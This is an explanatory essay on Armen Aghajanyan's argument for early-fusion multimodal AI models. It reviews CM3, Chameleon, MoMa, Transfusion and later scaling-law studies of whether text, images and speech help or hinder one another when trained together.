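# Armen Aghajanyan's case for early-fusion multimodality as a route to general AI

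## What does Aghajanyan claim, and what is early fusion?

Armen Aghajanyan is a machine-learning researcher who works on multimodal models, which are neural networks that handle several kinds of data (modalities), such as text, images, speech and code. Many such systems begin as language models, and engineers add vision or hearing afterwards. Aghajanyan has pursued an alternative since 2022, first at Meta and now at his own company, Perceptron. He favours feeding every modality into one shared network from its first layer, which researchers call early fusion, and training that network on all the data together. He has mostly not addressed in public whether this is also a better route to general AI, meaning a system that can take on most intellectual tasks.

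Aghajanyan started programming at about twelve. He told Itel.am, an Armenian news site, that a paper he wrote in high school got him an internship at Microsoft. In 2018 he joined FAIR, the AI research laboratory of Facebook (now Meta), where he stayed for nearly six years. He and Akshat Shrivastava, another FAIR researcher, founded Perceptron in Bellevue, Washington, in November 2024, though VentureBeat found a corporate filing from October 2024 that lists both men.

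### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes the sequence of tokens and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

Training uses the same prediction. The model sees real text, and at each position a formula penalises it according to the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The average penalty is the training loss:

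$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum. If it gave the correct token a probability of one in a hundred, the token adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce $L$. The same formula applies when $x_t$ is a piece of an image instead of text, provided that images are also represented as entries in a vocabulary.

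Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models grow, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this regularity. A common form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is a floor that no amount of either can lower. Researchers estimate the constants from many smaller training runs and then use the formula to predict what a large one will achieve. The returns diminish: if $\alpha$ were 0.3, doubling the parameters would shrink the middle term by only about 19 percent. And if the data run out, the last term stops falling however large the model becomes. This is why people who think in terms of scaling care so much about where the next trillion tokens will come from.

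### One photograph, two designs

Aghajanyan helped build Chameleon, an early-fusion model, at Meta. Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* explained Chameleon with the example of someone photographing the inside of a refrigerator and asking what they can cook with the contents.

In the more usual design, the photograph first goes to a vision encoder, a network that has already learned to represent images. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and, over many layers, turns them into vectors, lists of numbers that describe what each part of the picture contains. The language model cannot use these vectors directly, so a small component called an adapter converts them. A post on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, treats a projection layer as the standard adapter. This layer multiplies each vector by a matrix of learned weights to produce a vector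 of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The converted vectors go into the sequence, followed by the question's text tokens, and the language model predicts its answer token by token.

This is late fusion, since the photograph passes through a separate network before it is combined with the text. Engineers can use existing models for two of the three parts. Aghajanyan's company, Perceptron, did so for its first open model, *Isaac-0.1-Base*, whose listed base is an existing language model and an existing image encoder. Muse Glimmer, a 2026 model, still sends images and video through a separate encoder with 2 billion parameters, according to its Hugging Face page. But the converted image vectors are continuous values, not entries in a vocabulary, so the model can take in a photograph but cannot predict one. It outputs probabilities over text tokens and needs another component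 to generate an image.

Chameleon treats the refrigerator differently. An image tokenizer turns a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 discrete tokens, each of them one of 8,192 possible entries, as a summary of *Chameleon* explains. That is one token for every 256 pixels. The complete vocabulary has 65,536 entries, with the image tokens among them, so the photograph and the question form a single sequence: 1,024 image tokens, then perhaps ten text tokens. The same layers with the same parameters process all of them. At every position the model gives a probability to each of the 65,536 entries, so the next token may be a piece of a word or a piece of a picture. If the model goes on to predict another 1,024 image tokens, the tokenizer can run in reverse and turn them into a picture of the finished dish. (Meta left this ability out of the version that it released to the public, which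 produces only text.)

Chameleon's developers wrote that it works "without the need for modality-specific components", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta introduces Chameleon, a state-of-the-art multimodal model*. That is true of the shared network but not quite of the whole system, because the image tokenizer handles only images and is trained separately from the main model. The tokenizer also discards a lot of information, so details such as the label on a jar at the back of the shelf may be lost. Each token is a choice among 8,192 entries, which carries 13 bits, so 1,024 tokens can hold at most about 1.7 kilobytes, while the photograph's raw pixels take up about 786 kilobytes.

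In both designs, the tokens of the question can draw on the image at every layer of the language model. The difference is that late fusion first uses a separate network to represent the refrigerator, and that network has no access to the question.

### What Aghajanyan has said

His earliest known statement of the position is in an interview with Itel.am. The interview is undated but very probably from 2023, since he mentions almost five years at Meta since 2018 and discusses CM3Leon, an image-and-text model that Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), including Aghajanyan, presented in July of that year. He recalled that Meta was trailing the field when OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared. "We skipped the text only, but focused on multiple modalities at once," he said, listing text, image, audio, video and code. He was describing his research group's choice of direction, and did not argue in the interview that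 a text-only model would fail.

The stronger statement dates from May 2024, when Meta presented Chameleon. In posts on X, Aghajanyan described the model as only the start of Meta's effort to share what it knew about the next paradigm of scale, and said that the future belonged to early-fusion models. The Decoder's *Meta's Chameleon AI model blends text and images* paraphrased these posts instead of quoting them, so the exact strength of the claim is uncertain. Tom's Guide quoted him as saying that the models "were done training 5 months ago" and that the team had "progressed significantly since then". In referring to the next paradigm of scale, he goes beyond the interview and predicts that the next large gains from adding parameters and data will come from early-fusion models.

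After Aghajanyan left Meta, his focus shifted somewhat. His newer work clearly follows from his earlier work, but "early fusion" is no longer the slogan. VentureBeat reports that in his launch posts of late 2024, he said he had "joined forces" with Shrivastava to build AI for the physical world. When Perceptron released Mk1, a video analysis model, in May 2026, he said in the company's announcement, "We built Perceptron to make the physical world legible to AI systems." The rest of his statement was about price. Perceptron's recruitment page says it aims to build multimodal intelligence that processes video, audio, text and sensor data in real time, and VentureBeat notes that the company considers Chameleon one of the predecessors of its models.

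Aghajanyan does not say in any of these statements that early fusion leads to general AI, or that general AI requires it. He comes closest in the Itel.am interview, where he expects AI to fundamentally change biology, robotics and defence, and says that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could already replace part of the workforce. He does not connect these claims to multimodal training. If anything, the GPT-4 example weakens the connection, since people knew GPT-4 mainly as a system that wrote text. His statements are most fairly read as a claim about how best to scale models, which others may extend to general AI.

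### The reasons behind the position

The interview and the posts give few reasons. Those come from the Chameleon team, and he shares responsibility for them, since *Chameleon Sets New Benchmarks in AI Image-Text Tasks* credits him as a joint first author and one of two leads for pre-training, the main phase of training.

One reason for early fusion is shared representation. If the same parameters process the word "egg" and a picture of an egg, what the model learns from either can serve both, and it can reason over the two together. Tom's Guide relays the overly strong claim that models with separate encoders cannot do such joint reasoning. A language model with an encoder attached can suggest an omelette from a picture of the refrigerator, and VentureBeat's article on Chameleon says that late fusion works well but limits how far a model can integrate information across modalities. The defensible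 claim is that early fusion integrates that information better, and only experiments can show how much better.

The team also wanted a model that could produce images and text in any order, as the abstract of *Chameleon* puts it. Such a model could add a picture after each step of a recipe, or write a caption and then produce the image it describes. This ability follows directly from the single vocabulary. It matters a good deal for making illustrated documents, but much less for getting a robot to recognise a jar.

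Early fusion is also a claim about scale. The scaling law above predicts lower loss with more tokens, and images are an enormous source of them. Chameleon's training set drew 1.5 trillion tokens from 1.4 billion image-text pairs, about half as many as the 2.9 trillion from text and code alone. But $D$ counts image and text tokens equally, and the argument works only if training on one kind lowers the loss on the other, or at least does not raise it. The loss could rise because a model of fixed size has to divide its capacity among everything it learns. Aghajanyan and his colleagues measured this trade-off in 2023, in a study of scaling laws for mixed modalities.

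The last reason is that early fusion removes a bottleneck. An encoder passes on only what it was trained to keep. If it was trained to match pictures to captions, it may lose details that captions rarely mention, and no later layer can recover them. This argument seems right as far as it goes, though engineers can reduce the problem by continuing to train the encoder along with the language model. The argument also counts against Chameleon, whose image tokenizer compresses every photograph to 1.7 kilobytes before the shared network receives it. It favors a network that works on something close to raw pixels over one that uses discrete image tokens.

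### Four claims, not one

That tension suggests that "early fusion is the future" bundles together several things which a person could accept or reject one at a time:

1. Modalities should merge at the input, with no separate encoder for each.
2. Every modality should become discrete tokens, and the model should learn them all with one next-token loss.
3. Training should be joint from the start, with no finished language model to build on.
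4. Systems built in this way will be more general than the alternatives.

Chameleon combines the design choices in the first three, so its results, good or bad, cannot by themselves tell anyone which choice was responsible.

Merging at the input does not require discrete image tokens. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, 2025) defines early-fusion models as ones that process raw inputs without a dedicated vision encoder, and a model can do that with continuous values taken straight from patches of pixels. One network can even predict text as tokens while generating images by diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. So a success for early fusion in Shukor's sense is not evidence for image tokenizers, nor would a tokenizer that loses too much detail be evidence against early fusion. Loss figures do not settle whether discrete tokens or continuous values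 work better, because the loss on image tokens depends on the tokenizer, and a cruder one may make the next token easier to guess. A comparison has to use a task that both kinds of model can do, such as answering questions about the same photographs.

Joint training from scratch is also separable from early fusion. Researchers can train an encoder and a language model together from the first step, which is native multimodal training with late fusion. The 457 models in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* include both early-fusion and late-fusion designs trained this way. Such a study can show which design is better when everything is trained from scratch, but not whether training from scratch is a good choice. The same paper describes the usual practice of connecting an encoder to a finished language model as remarkably sample-efficient, meaning that it needs comparatively little multimodal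 data, and a laboratory that already has a strong language model has an obvious reason to prefer it. Early fusion can also start from an existing language model. Perceptron's *Isaac 0.5*, a 2026 model for robots, puts text, vision and robot state into one shared sequence but uses a backbone from the Qwen family.

Of Aghajanyan's claims, the one about generality is the hardest to support with scaling experiments, partly because "general" has two meanings here. A model can be more general in that it accepts and produces more kinds of data, which early fusion with a single vocabulary achieves almost by construction. General AI also requires competence at unfamiliar tasks, and a lower loss on held-out images and text is at best an indirect sign of that. Even if early fusion needs the least compute to reach a given loss, the resulting model could be no closer to general AI than a stronger language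 model with an adapter.

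## What did CM3 and Chameleon show?

Chameleon grew out of CM3, a family of models that Aghajanyan, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained on whole web pages instead of pairs of pictures and captions. They stripped the HTML of a set of news articles and all of English Wikipedia down to text, links and images, keeping everything in page order. They resized each image to 256 by 256 pixels, used an image tokenizer to turn it into 256 tokens, and put those tokens where the image's address had been. The resulting dataset had 61 million documents and 25 million distinct images, for a total of 223 billion tokens.

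### Filling a gap from both sides

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it learns from every token but can't use the text that follows. Older masked models, such as BERT, fill gaps using context from both sides, but they learn from only about 15 percent of the tokens. CM3's "causally masked" objective gets most of both benefits by rearranging the document. It cuts out a span, leaves a placeholder in the gap, and moves the span to the end of the document behind a copy of the placeholder. The model then predicts the rearranged sequence from left to right as usual.

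Aghajanyan and colleagues give an example from Wikipedia, a sentence about Egyptian kings in which the word "Memphis" is a link. In HTML, the title of the linked article comes before the word that readers see:

- **Page order:** Manetho writes that these kings ruled from → link title: *Memphis, Egypt* → visible word: *Memphis*
- **Rearranged:** Manetho writes that these kings ruled from → link title: *GAP* → visible word: *Memphis* → rest of the page → *GAP*: *Memphis, Egypt*

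In page order, the model has to predict the link title before it reaches the word "Memphis". In the rearranged version, it already has that word and the rest of the page, so it only has to work out that this is Memphis in Egypt, not Tennessee. If the gap holds an image, the model can also use the paragraphs on both sides of it.

The gaps are few and long. Their number comes from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, with zero rounded up to one, so about 74 percent of documents have a single gap. Both ends of the gap are random positions, so a single gap covers a third of the document on average. The model is therefore trained to generate whole passages and pictures, not just missing words.

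### What one model could do by prompting

HTML also served as the way to give CM3 a task. An image tag with its description filled in led the model to continue with image tokens, while an image with a gap in place of the description led it to write a caption. A gap in the page's title produced a headline, in effect a summary. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got these 2022 scores without any training for the particular task:

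| Task and measure | CM3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Images from captions (FID, lower is better) | 29.56 | about 28 for DALL-E, 12.24 for GLIDE |
| Captioning (BERTScore F1) | 0.785 | none given |
| Telling apart entities with the same name (F1) | 79.0 | 88.8 for a system trained on the task |
| One-sentence news summaries (ROUGE-1) | 24.86 | 22.34 for HTLM, its text-only predecessor |

FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. The captioning score rose to 0.864 when CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, picked the best of 128 attempts. Only the largest CM3 model could write useful captions.

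CM3's breadth is impressive for early 2022, though specialised systems did better on most of these tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues also fine-tuned CM3 on standard language tests, where it roughly matched T5, a text-only model. They concluded that learning image tokens does not harm a model's grasp of language. That conclusion seems too strong, because they did not train a copy of CM3 without the images to compare it with.

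The successor, CM3leon (2023), had more training data but not more parameters. Its largest version had 7 billion. In *Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models*, Yu and colleagues trained that version on 2.4 trillion tokens, added related documents from a search system to each example, and then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. It reached an FID of 4.88, a record at the time, using two retrieved documents for each picture, and 10.82 without them. It did worse at answering questions about images. It scored 23.8 percent on a test that requires outside knowledge, compared with 44.7 percent for Flamingo-9B, a late-fusion model. A likely reason is that CM3leon's training data had only about 3 billion tokens of text, compared with 100 billion for Flamingo.

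### How Chameleon works

Chameleon (May 2024) was trained on far more text than CM3. Its image tokenizer turns each picture into 1,024 tokens. For each token, it computes a vector for one region of the picture, finds the nearest vector in a codebook of 8,192 entries and keeps only that entry's number. A transformer based on Meta's Llama 2 language model then processes the image and text tokens as one sequence.

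Meta trained versions of Chameleon with 7 and 34 billion parameters. According to VentureBeat, the data set held 4.4 trillion tokens of text, image-text pairs and documents that mix text and images. For the first 80 percent of training, the models used very large collections of unlabelled data, according to a summary of *Chameleon*. The team then reduced the share of those collections and mixed in smaller ones of higher quality. A last round of fine-tuning covered text, code, conversations about images, image generation, mixed documents and safety. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) puts the training total at about 10 trillion tokens, so the models must have gone through the data more than twice.

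### Why training became unstable

Large Chameleon models became unstable during long training runs. The team traced this to the softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss doesn't penalize the scores for drifting upward together. The team's explanation for the drift is that text and images share the same weights and longer vectors give a modality more influence, so the two compete and their vectors gradually lengthen. Over a long run, the values exceed what the 16-bit format used in training can represent, and training breaks down.

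Every attention layer also contains a softmax, which sets how much each token draws on the others. It takes in scores of the form $q \cdot k / \sqrt{d}$, where $q$ is a "query" vector, $k$ is a "key" vector, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. Query-key normalization rescales both vectors to a fixed length of about $\sqrt{d}$ before multiplying them. This keeps the score between about $-\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{d}$, apart from a learned scaling factor.

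The second fix moves the other normalization layers. Llama 2 normalizes the input of each block $F$ and adds the result to the running representation, $x + F(\text{norm}(x))$, so the block's output can grow without limit. Chameleon uses $x + \text{norm}(F(x))$, which limits how much each block can add. The team also added a small penalty to keep the scores fed into the final softmax from growing.

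These fixes worsened performance. In *Transfusion*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested them on a text-only model with 0.76 billion parameters, and its perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) rose from 10.1 to 11.0. When the team left the fixes out of their own Chameleon-style runs, the instability came back.

### How good was Chameleon?

Chameleon's scores are from 2024, and current models are far ahead of them. On text, the 34-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on five of eight tests of common sense and reading comprehension. In figures that Zhou and colleagues collected on a similar set of tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.1 percent, against 66.3 for the Llama 2 of the same size. It is fair to conclude that a model can learn images and still be good at text. But Chameleon was trained on 6 trillion text tokens and Llama 2 on only 2 trillion,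 so the scores don't show that the images helped.

VentureBeat reported that the 34-billion-parameter Chameleon model outperformed Flamingo and IDEFICS, an open reproduction of Flamingo, at captioning images and answering questions about them, and needed fewer examples in the prompt. Image generation was weaker. The 7-billion-parameter model had an FID of 26.74, only slightly better than CM3's two years earlier.

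The result that drew the most attention came from a human evaluation. Annotators wrote prompts that call for both text and pictures, and 1,048 remained after filtering. Google's Gemini-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V answered only in text, so the team had them write image captions and gave these to DALL-E 3, an image generator. Three annotators then compared each of Chameleon's answers with another model's, without knowing which was which. Chameleon-34B had a preference rate of 60.4 percent against Gemini-Pro and 51.6 percent against GPT-4V.

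The lead over Gemini-Pro is real, but the result against GPT-4V is a draw, since with 1,048 prompts chance alone can easily shift such a rate by 1.5 points. The prompts also suited Chameleon, because they asked for the mixed documents it was built to produce and none required reading text in a picture or interpreting a chart or infographic. According to the summary of *Chameleon*, the annotators were not told to avoid such tasks. Even on these prompts, Chameleon did well at brainstorming and comparisons but less well at identifying things and reasoning.

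Chameleon shows that early fusion with discrete tokens is feasible at 34 billion parameters, which had been in doubt. It does not show that this approach is better than late fusion, because it has no comparison with a late-fusion model trained on the same data with the same compute. Flamingo, GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro differ from Chameleon in size, data and fine-tuning as well as in design.

### The objection to discrete image tokens

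The lack of charts and documents in the evaluation matters because discrete image tokens should do worst at reading text. In 2022, Aghajanyan and colleagues had already written that most of CM3's captioning failures came from texture lost in tokenizing, and they mentioned blurred lettering on a bus and at a train station.

The *Kelix Technical Report* (2026), by Kuaishou's OneRec Team, quantifies the loss. The vector that a vision encoder produces for one image patch takes up about 2 kilobytes, while a single token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Much of the vector is redundant, but replacing it with a token about 0.1 percent of its size probably discards useful information too.

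Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared the two approaches directly in August 2024. Their model, Transfusion, also trains one transformer from scratch on text and images together, but it keeps the images as continuous vectors. It predicts text token by token and generates images by diffusion. For comparison they trained models with Chameleon's recipe on the same data with the same compute, and even built the two image compressors alike except for the codebook step. With 7 billion parameters and 0.5 trillion tokens, the results were:

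| Measure | Transfusion | Chameleon recipe | Compute Transfusion needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation (FID, lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 2.9% |
| Captioning (CIDEr, higher is better) | 27.2 | 18.0 | 21.8% |
| Web text (perplexity, lower is better) | 7.72 | 8.41 | 48.9% |
| Language tests (accuracy) | 61.5 | 59.1 | 60.0% |

The gap in image generation is very large, but the codebook is not the only possible cause. Transfusion also lets every patch of an image draw on every other patch, whereas in Chameleon each image token can draw only on earlier ones. In a smaller Transfusion model, this change alone improved the FID from 61.3 to 20.3 and the captioning score from 12.7 to 16.0. So the comparison counts against Chameleon's recipe as a whole, and it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to discrete tokens.

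The text results are more informative, because two-way attention within images made no difference to perplexity. Adding diffusion on images to a text-only model raised its perplexity by 0.3. Chameleon's stability fixes raised the same model's perplexity by 0.9, and adding its image tokens raised it by another 0.8. Zhou and colleagues suggest that image tokens compete with words for probability in the output, or that diffusion needs fewer parameters and leaves more for text, but they did not test either explanation.

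Transfusion is also an early-fusion model, so these results count only against the claim that everything should become discrete tokens. That claim looked weak for about two years.

More recent work suggests that the problem was too few bits per image patch. The Kelix model describes each patch with several tokens (eight, for example) and adds their vectors together so that the sequence doesn't get longer. It scored 86.7 on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images. The best earlier model with discrete tokens scored 70.4, and Qwen2.5-VL, a model of similar size with continuous image features, scored 86.4.

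The cleanest test is *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which converted one vision encoder's output to discrete tokens at different levels of detail and trained an otherwise identical model on each version. At 14 bits per patch, close to Chameleon's 13, the model averaged 51.2 over eight benchmarks. At 224 bits it averaged 65.3, slightly above the 64.6 achieved with the original continuous features. The OCRBench score, here out of 1,000, rose from 367 to 663, compared with 676 for the continuous version.

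So discrete tokens need not lose anything that matters for answering questions about images. But both systems start from a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained language model, components that Chameleon was supposed to make unnecessary. Zou and colleagues also tested only image understanding, not generation. Their results support discrete tokens but not the rest of Chameleon's design. Nobody has shown that a model trained from scratch would gain as much from the extra bits.

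### MoMa and the limits of sharing

Aghajanyan soon moved away from fully shared weights. In July 2024 he was a joint first author of *MoMa*, with Xi Victoria Lin and Akshat Shrivastava, later his co-founder at Perceptron. MoMa keeps Chameleon's discrete tokens and single sequence but changes the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and hold roughly two thirds of a transformer layer's parameters. It replaces each block with several blocks called experts, each of which processes only some of the tokens. A learned router selects the experts for each token. Some experts handle only text and the others only images. The attention layers, where tokens exchange information, stay shared.

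Lin and colleagues compared models that use the same compute per token, at sizes up to the equivalent of an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters. With four text experts and four image experts, MoMa reached the ordinary model's training loss with 3.7 times less compute. Most of that gain came from using experts at all, since a model with eight experts shared by both modalities needed 3 times less compute. Separating the experts by modality increased the reduction for images from 2.8 times to 5.2 times but lowered it for text from 3 times to 2.6 times. The model with shared experts also did slightly better on common-sense questions, scoring 54.8 percent against 54.2. The models were small, and Lin and colleagues considered them too undertrained to meaningfully test the images and captions they generate.

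Still, the result weakens one argument for early fusion, that the same parameters should process the word "egg" and a picture of an egg. For images, at least, it was more efficient to use separate parameters in most of the network and let the modalities interact only in attention. Later research supports this. Tong, Fan and Nguyen (2026) did not assign experts to modalities in *Beyond Language Modeling*, but the experts came to specialise by modality anyway. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) uses separate feed-forward layers for text and images by default. Both papers build on Transfusion rather than Chameleon, though the second also tests a version with discrete image tokens as a check.

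## Do modalities help or hinder one another when trained together?

MoMa's use of separate experts for text and images suggests that the two modalities interfere with each other when they share all their weights. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) had tried to measure this the year before Chameleon. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, they ran more than 250 training experiments to find out when a second modality raises a model's loss and when it lowers it. They concluded that two modalities compete in small models and start to help each other once the model and the data are large enough.

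The study covers seven modalities: text, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, code, and molecules written as strings of symbols. Because code and molecules are also text in a sense, the team counted two data sets as different modalities if a model trained on the first had a perplexity on the second more than three times as high as on its own data. The team converted all the data into discrete tokens from one vocabulary of 65,536 entries, using 1,024 tokens per image and 50 per second of speech. It then trained ordinary transformers from scratch with CM3's causally masked objective.

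For each modality, they trained models of seven sizes, from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 5, 10 and 100 billion tokens. Then they did the same for seven pairs, taking half the tokens from each side:

- captioned images with text, with code, and with transcribed speech
- speech with text, and with code
- code with text, and with molecules

### The law for two modalities

For a single modality, the study uses the scaling law given earlier, with separate constants for each. For two modalities $i$ and $j$, the law is

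$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_i + L_j) - C + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L_i$ and $L_j$ are the losses of two separate models, each with $N$ parameters and each trained on one of the modalities, and $D$ is the total number of tokens from both modalities. The other five letters are constants the team fitted for each pair. $C$ is the most that the two modalities can help each other, and it is zero if they have no information in common. The last two terms are penalties for sharing a model, the first of which shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grow.

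Joint training produces synergy when $C$ is larger than the sum of the two penalties, and competition when it is smaller. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where $C$ equals that sum the competition barrier.

Suppose, using invented coefficients, that $C = 0.10$, $A = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, and that there is enough data to hold the data term at 0.03. With 1 billion parameters, the model-size term is $20/178$, or about 0.11, so the total penalty is about 0.14. The joint model's loss is then about 0.04 higher than the average loss of the separate models, which is competition. With 30 billion parameters, the model-size term falls to about 0.05 and the total penalty to about 0.08, so the joint loss is about 0.02 lower than the average, which is synergy. Competition gives way to synergy at about 6.7 billion parameters. With less data, synergy would require a larger model, and if the data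 term were above 0.10, no model would be large enough to reach it.

(The coefficients in the preprint are no use for such a calculation. Those for text alone give a loss of about 18 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms, for a model with 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Guessing at random among 65,536 entries costs only 11.1, so the table must contain an error or an unstated change of units.)

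The comparison is demanding because the joint model has $N$ parameters while the two separate models have $2N$ in total, for the same total training compute. So even when a pair of modalities is exactly at the barrier, the joint model matches the two separate models with half as many parameters.

However, part of the conclusion follows from the formula. Both penalties shrink towards zero, so any pair with a positive $C$ must move from competition to synergy at some scale. A good fit to small models is therefore weak evidence that this shift happens. Better evidence would be a larger model that makes the shift at the scale the fitted curve predicts.

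### One prediction, tested once

The team ran that test for speech and text. They looked for the point on the barrier that required the least compute, using the usual estimate that training takes $6ND$ operations, and got 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Their nearest architecture had 30 billion parameters, and they trained it on 50 billion tokens to leave a margin for error (the paper's introduction gives 45 billion). They also trained models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on speech, one on text and one on both.

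The joint model with 30 billion parameters crossed the barrier, as predicted. The formula was fitted to models with no more than 6.7 billion parameters, so it extrapolated successfully by a factor of more than four, which is impressive with so many fitted constants. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the gain significant but show its size only as a curve of the joint model's perplexity relative to that of the separate models. The lowest mark on the axis is 0.9, so the gain was probably 10 percent at most.

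For the other six pairs, they trained no larger model to check the fitted law. They plotted extrapolated barriers for three of them: captioned images with text, captioned images with code, and code with text. The 2023 study therefore has only a forecast for images and text, the combination Chameleon depends on. The study also included no model in which an adapter or separate encoder feeds a language model, so its results concern joint training and can't show that early fusion is better than late fusion.

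### Taking turns

The average loss of a joint model falls smoothly during training, but the loss for each modality often does not. In one run of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the perplexity on speech stayed flat for about 15,000 steps, or 15 billion tokens, before falling again. The team compares this to coordinate ascent, which improves one variable at a time while holding the others fixed.

Larger models stalled less. The team's intuition, which is plausible, is that a model with spare capacity can improve on both modalities at once, whereas a small one has to trade one off against the other. The stalls can also mislead readers of short experiments, because a run that ends during one will make the interference look permanent.

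Scale reduces competition between modalities, as measured by loss, but it also makes a training run more likely to break down. The number of sudden spikes in the gradient, a common sign of unstable training, rose with model size and was higher for pairs of modalities that competed more. Chameleon's developers ran into this instability a year later.

### Are the pictures to blame?

In March 2026, Tong and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory and New York University looked more closely at vision. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. The model also trained on plain video had slightly lower perplexity on web text than the text-only model, while the one also trained on captioned images had the highest. Both visual datasets contained plenty of pictures, so the team blames the captions, whose wording differs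 from that of ordinary web pages. Across three sets of captions, the ones least like web text raised perplexity the most.

Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) estimates how kinds of text affect one another and finds the strongest synergy between code and science and between code and mathematics. By a standard measure of document similarity, these pairs are less alike than web text and books, which show no synergy. This supports the 2023 study's decision to count code as a modality that could help others. The evidence is somewhat thin because the data mixtures vary in only two effective directions, so it is hard to attribute a gain to one particular pair.

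Tong and colleagues also compared joint models with single-modality ones at equal compute ($10^{21}$ operations). They did this for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and for mixture-of-experts models like MoMa:

| Measure (lower is better) | Joint | Single modality |
|---|---|---|
| Dense: perplexity on web text | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Dense: image generation (FID) | 39.3 | 41.5 |
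| Mixture of experts: perplexity on web text | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Mixture of experts: image generation (FID) | 39.2 | 39.8 |

The differences are small, and in one case joint training is slightly worse, so "little interference" describes this better than "synergy". The gains were clearer in particular skills. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of other data did better at such questions than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone, even when the other data was plain text or unlabelled video.

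These models used about 1.5 billion parameters per token, far fewer than the 28 billion at which speech and text crossed the competition barrier in 2023. The 2023 law can account for part of the difference, because more data lowers the barrier and Tong's team used about twenty times as much. The design also differed. Their default model has separate feed-forward layers for text and images, and perplexity on text rose from 15.1 to 15.9 when all tokens shared these layers. The barrier therefore seems to depend on the model's design as well as on the two modalities.

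Two features of the study limit its support for Aghajanyan's position. The models generate images by diffusion, so their results are not evidence for discrete image tokens. And by default, a frozen, pretrained encoder processes the images before the shared network does. However, a version that took in raw pixels had the best text perplexity of all, so the encoder is not needed to protect text performance.

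### Which modality pays?

The 2023 law gives one number for each pair of modalities, averaged over both, which can hide harm to one of them. If joint training raised the loss on text by 0.03 and lowered the loss on speech by 0.07, the synergy under the law would be 0.02, even though the model would be worse at text.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, replaced it in October 2026 with a law that has a direction. (Luke Zettlemoyer, the last author of the 2023 study, is a co-author of this one and of Tong's.) They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio, with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters and up to 150 billion tokens. Like Chameleon, their models predict discrete tokens for every modality. Leaving out a correction for repeated data, the loss on modality $m$ is

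$$L_m = E_m + \frac{A_m}{\left[N\,e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\right]^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{B_m}{\left[D_m\,e^{\sum_{k\neq m} v_{k\to m}h_k}\right]^{\beta_m}}$$

Here $h_m$ is the share of the training tokens that belong to modality $m$. This is the ordinary scaling law with two adjustments. The coefficient $c_m$ expresses how much of the model's capacity $m$ loses to the other modalities, and $v_{k\to m}$ expresses how much the data of modality $k$ add to the value of $m$'s own data, or take away from it. For a mixture that is half one modality and half another, their fitted coefficients work out as follows:

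| Loss measured on | Other half | Parameters effectively available | Tokens effectively available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | images | 79% | 76% |
| Images | text | 65% | 75% |
| Audio | images | 39% | 67% |
| Audio | text | 39% | 95% |
| Text | audio | 79% | no reliable effect |
| Images | audio | 65% | no reliable effect |

Images do the most harm to the other modalities, and audio suffers the most. The damage is smaller than the share of effective tokens lost, since losing 24 percent of the effective text tokens raises the data term for text by only about 10 percent. Khandelwal and colleagues tested the law on three new runs, the largest with 12.6 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6 percent of the actual ones.

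When they split the image results into understanding and generation, they found that text helped understanding ($v = +0.40$) and hurt generation ($v = -0.72$). Tong's team found instead that adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved image generation. The most likely reason for the difference is that one team generated images as discrete tokens and the other by diffusion, though neither ran the comparison that would settle it. This explanation would fit the Transfusion results, in which discrete image tokens harmed text more than diffusion did.

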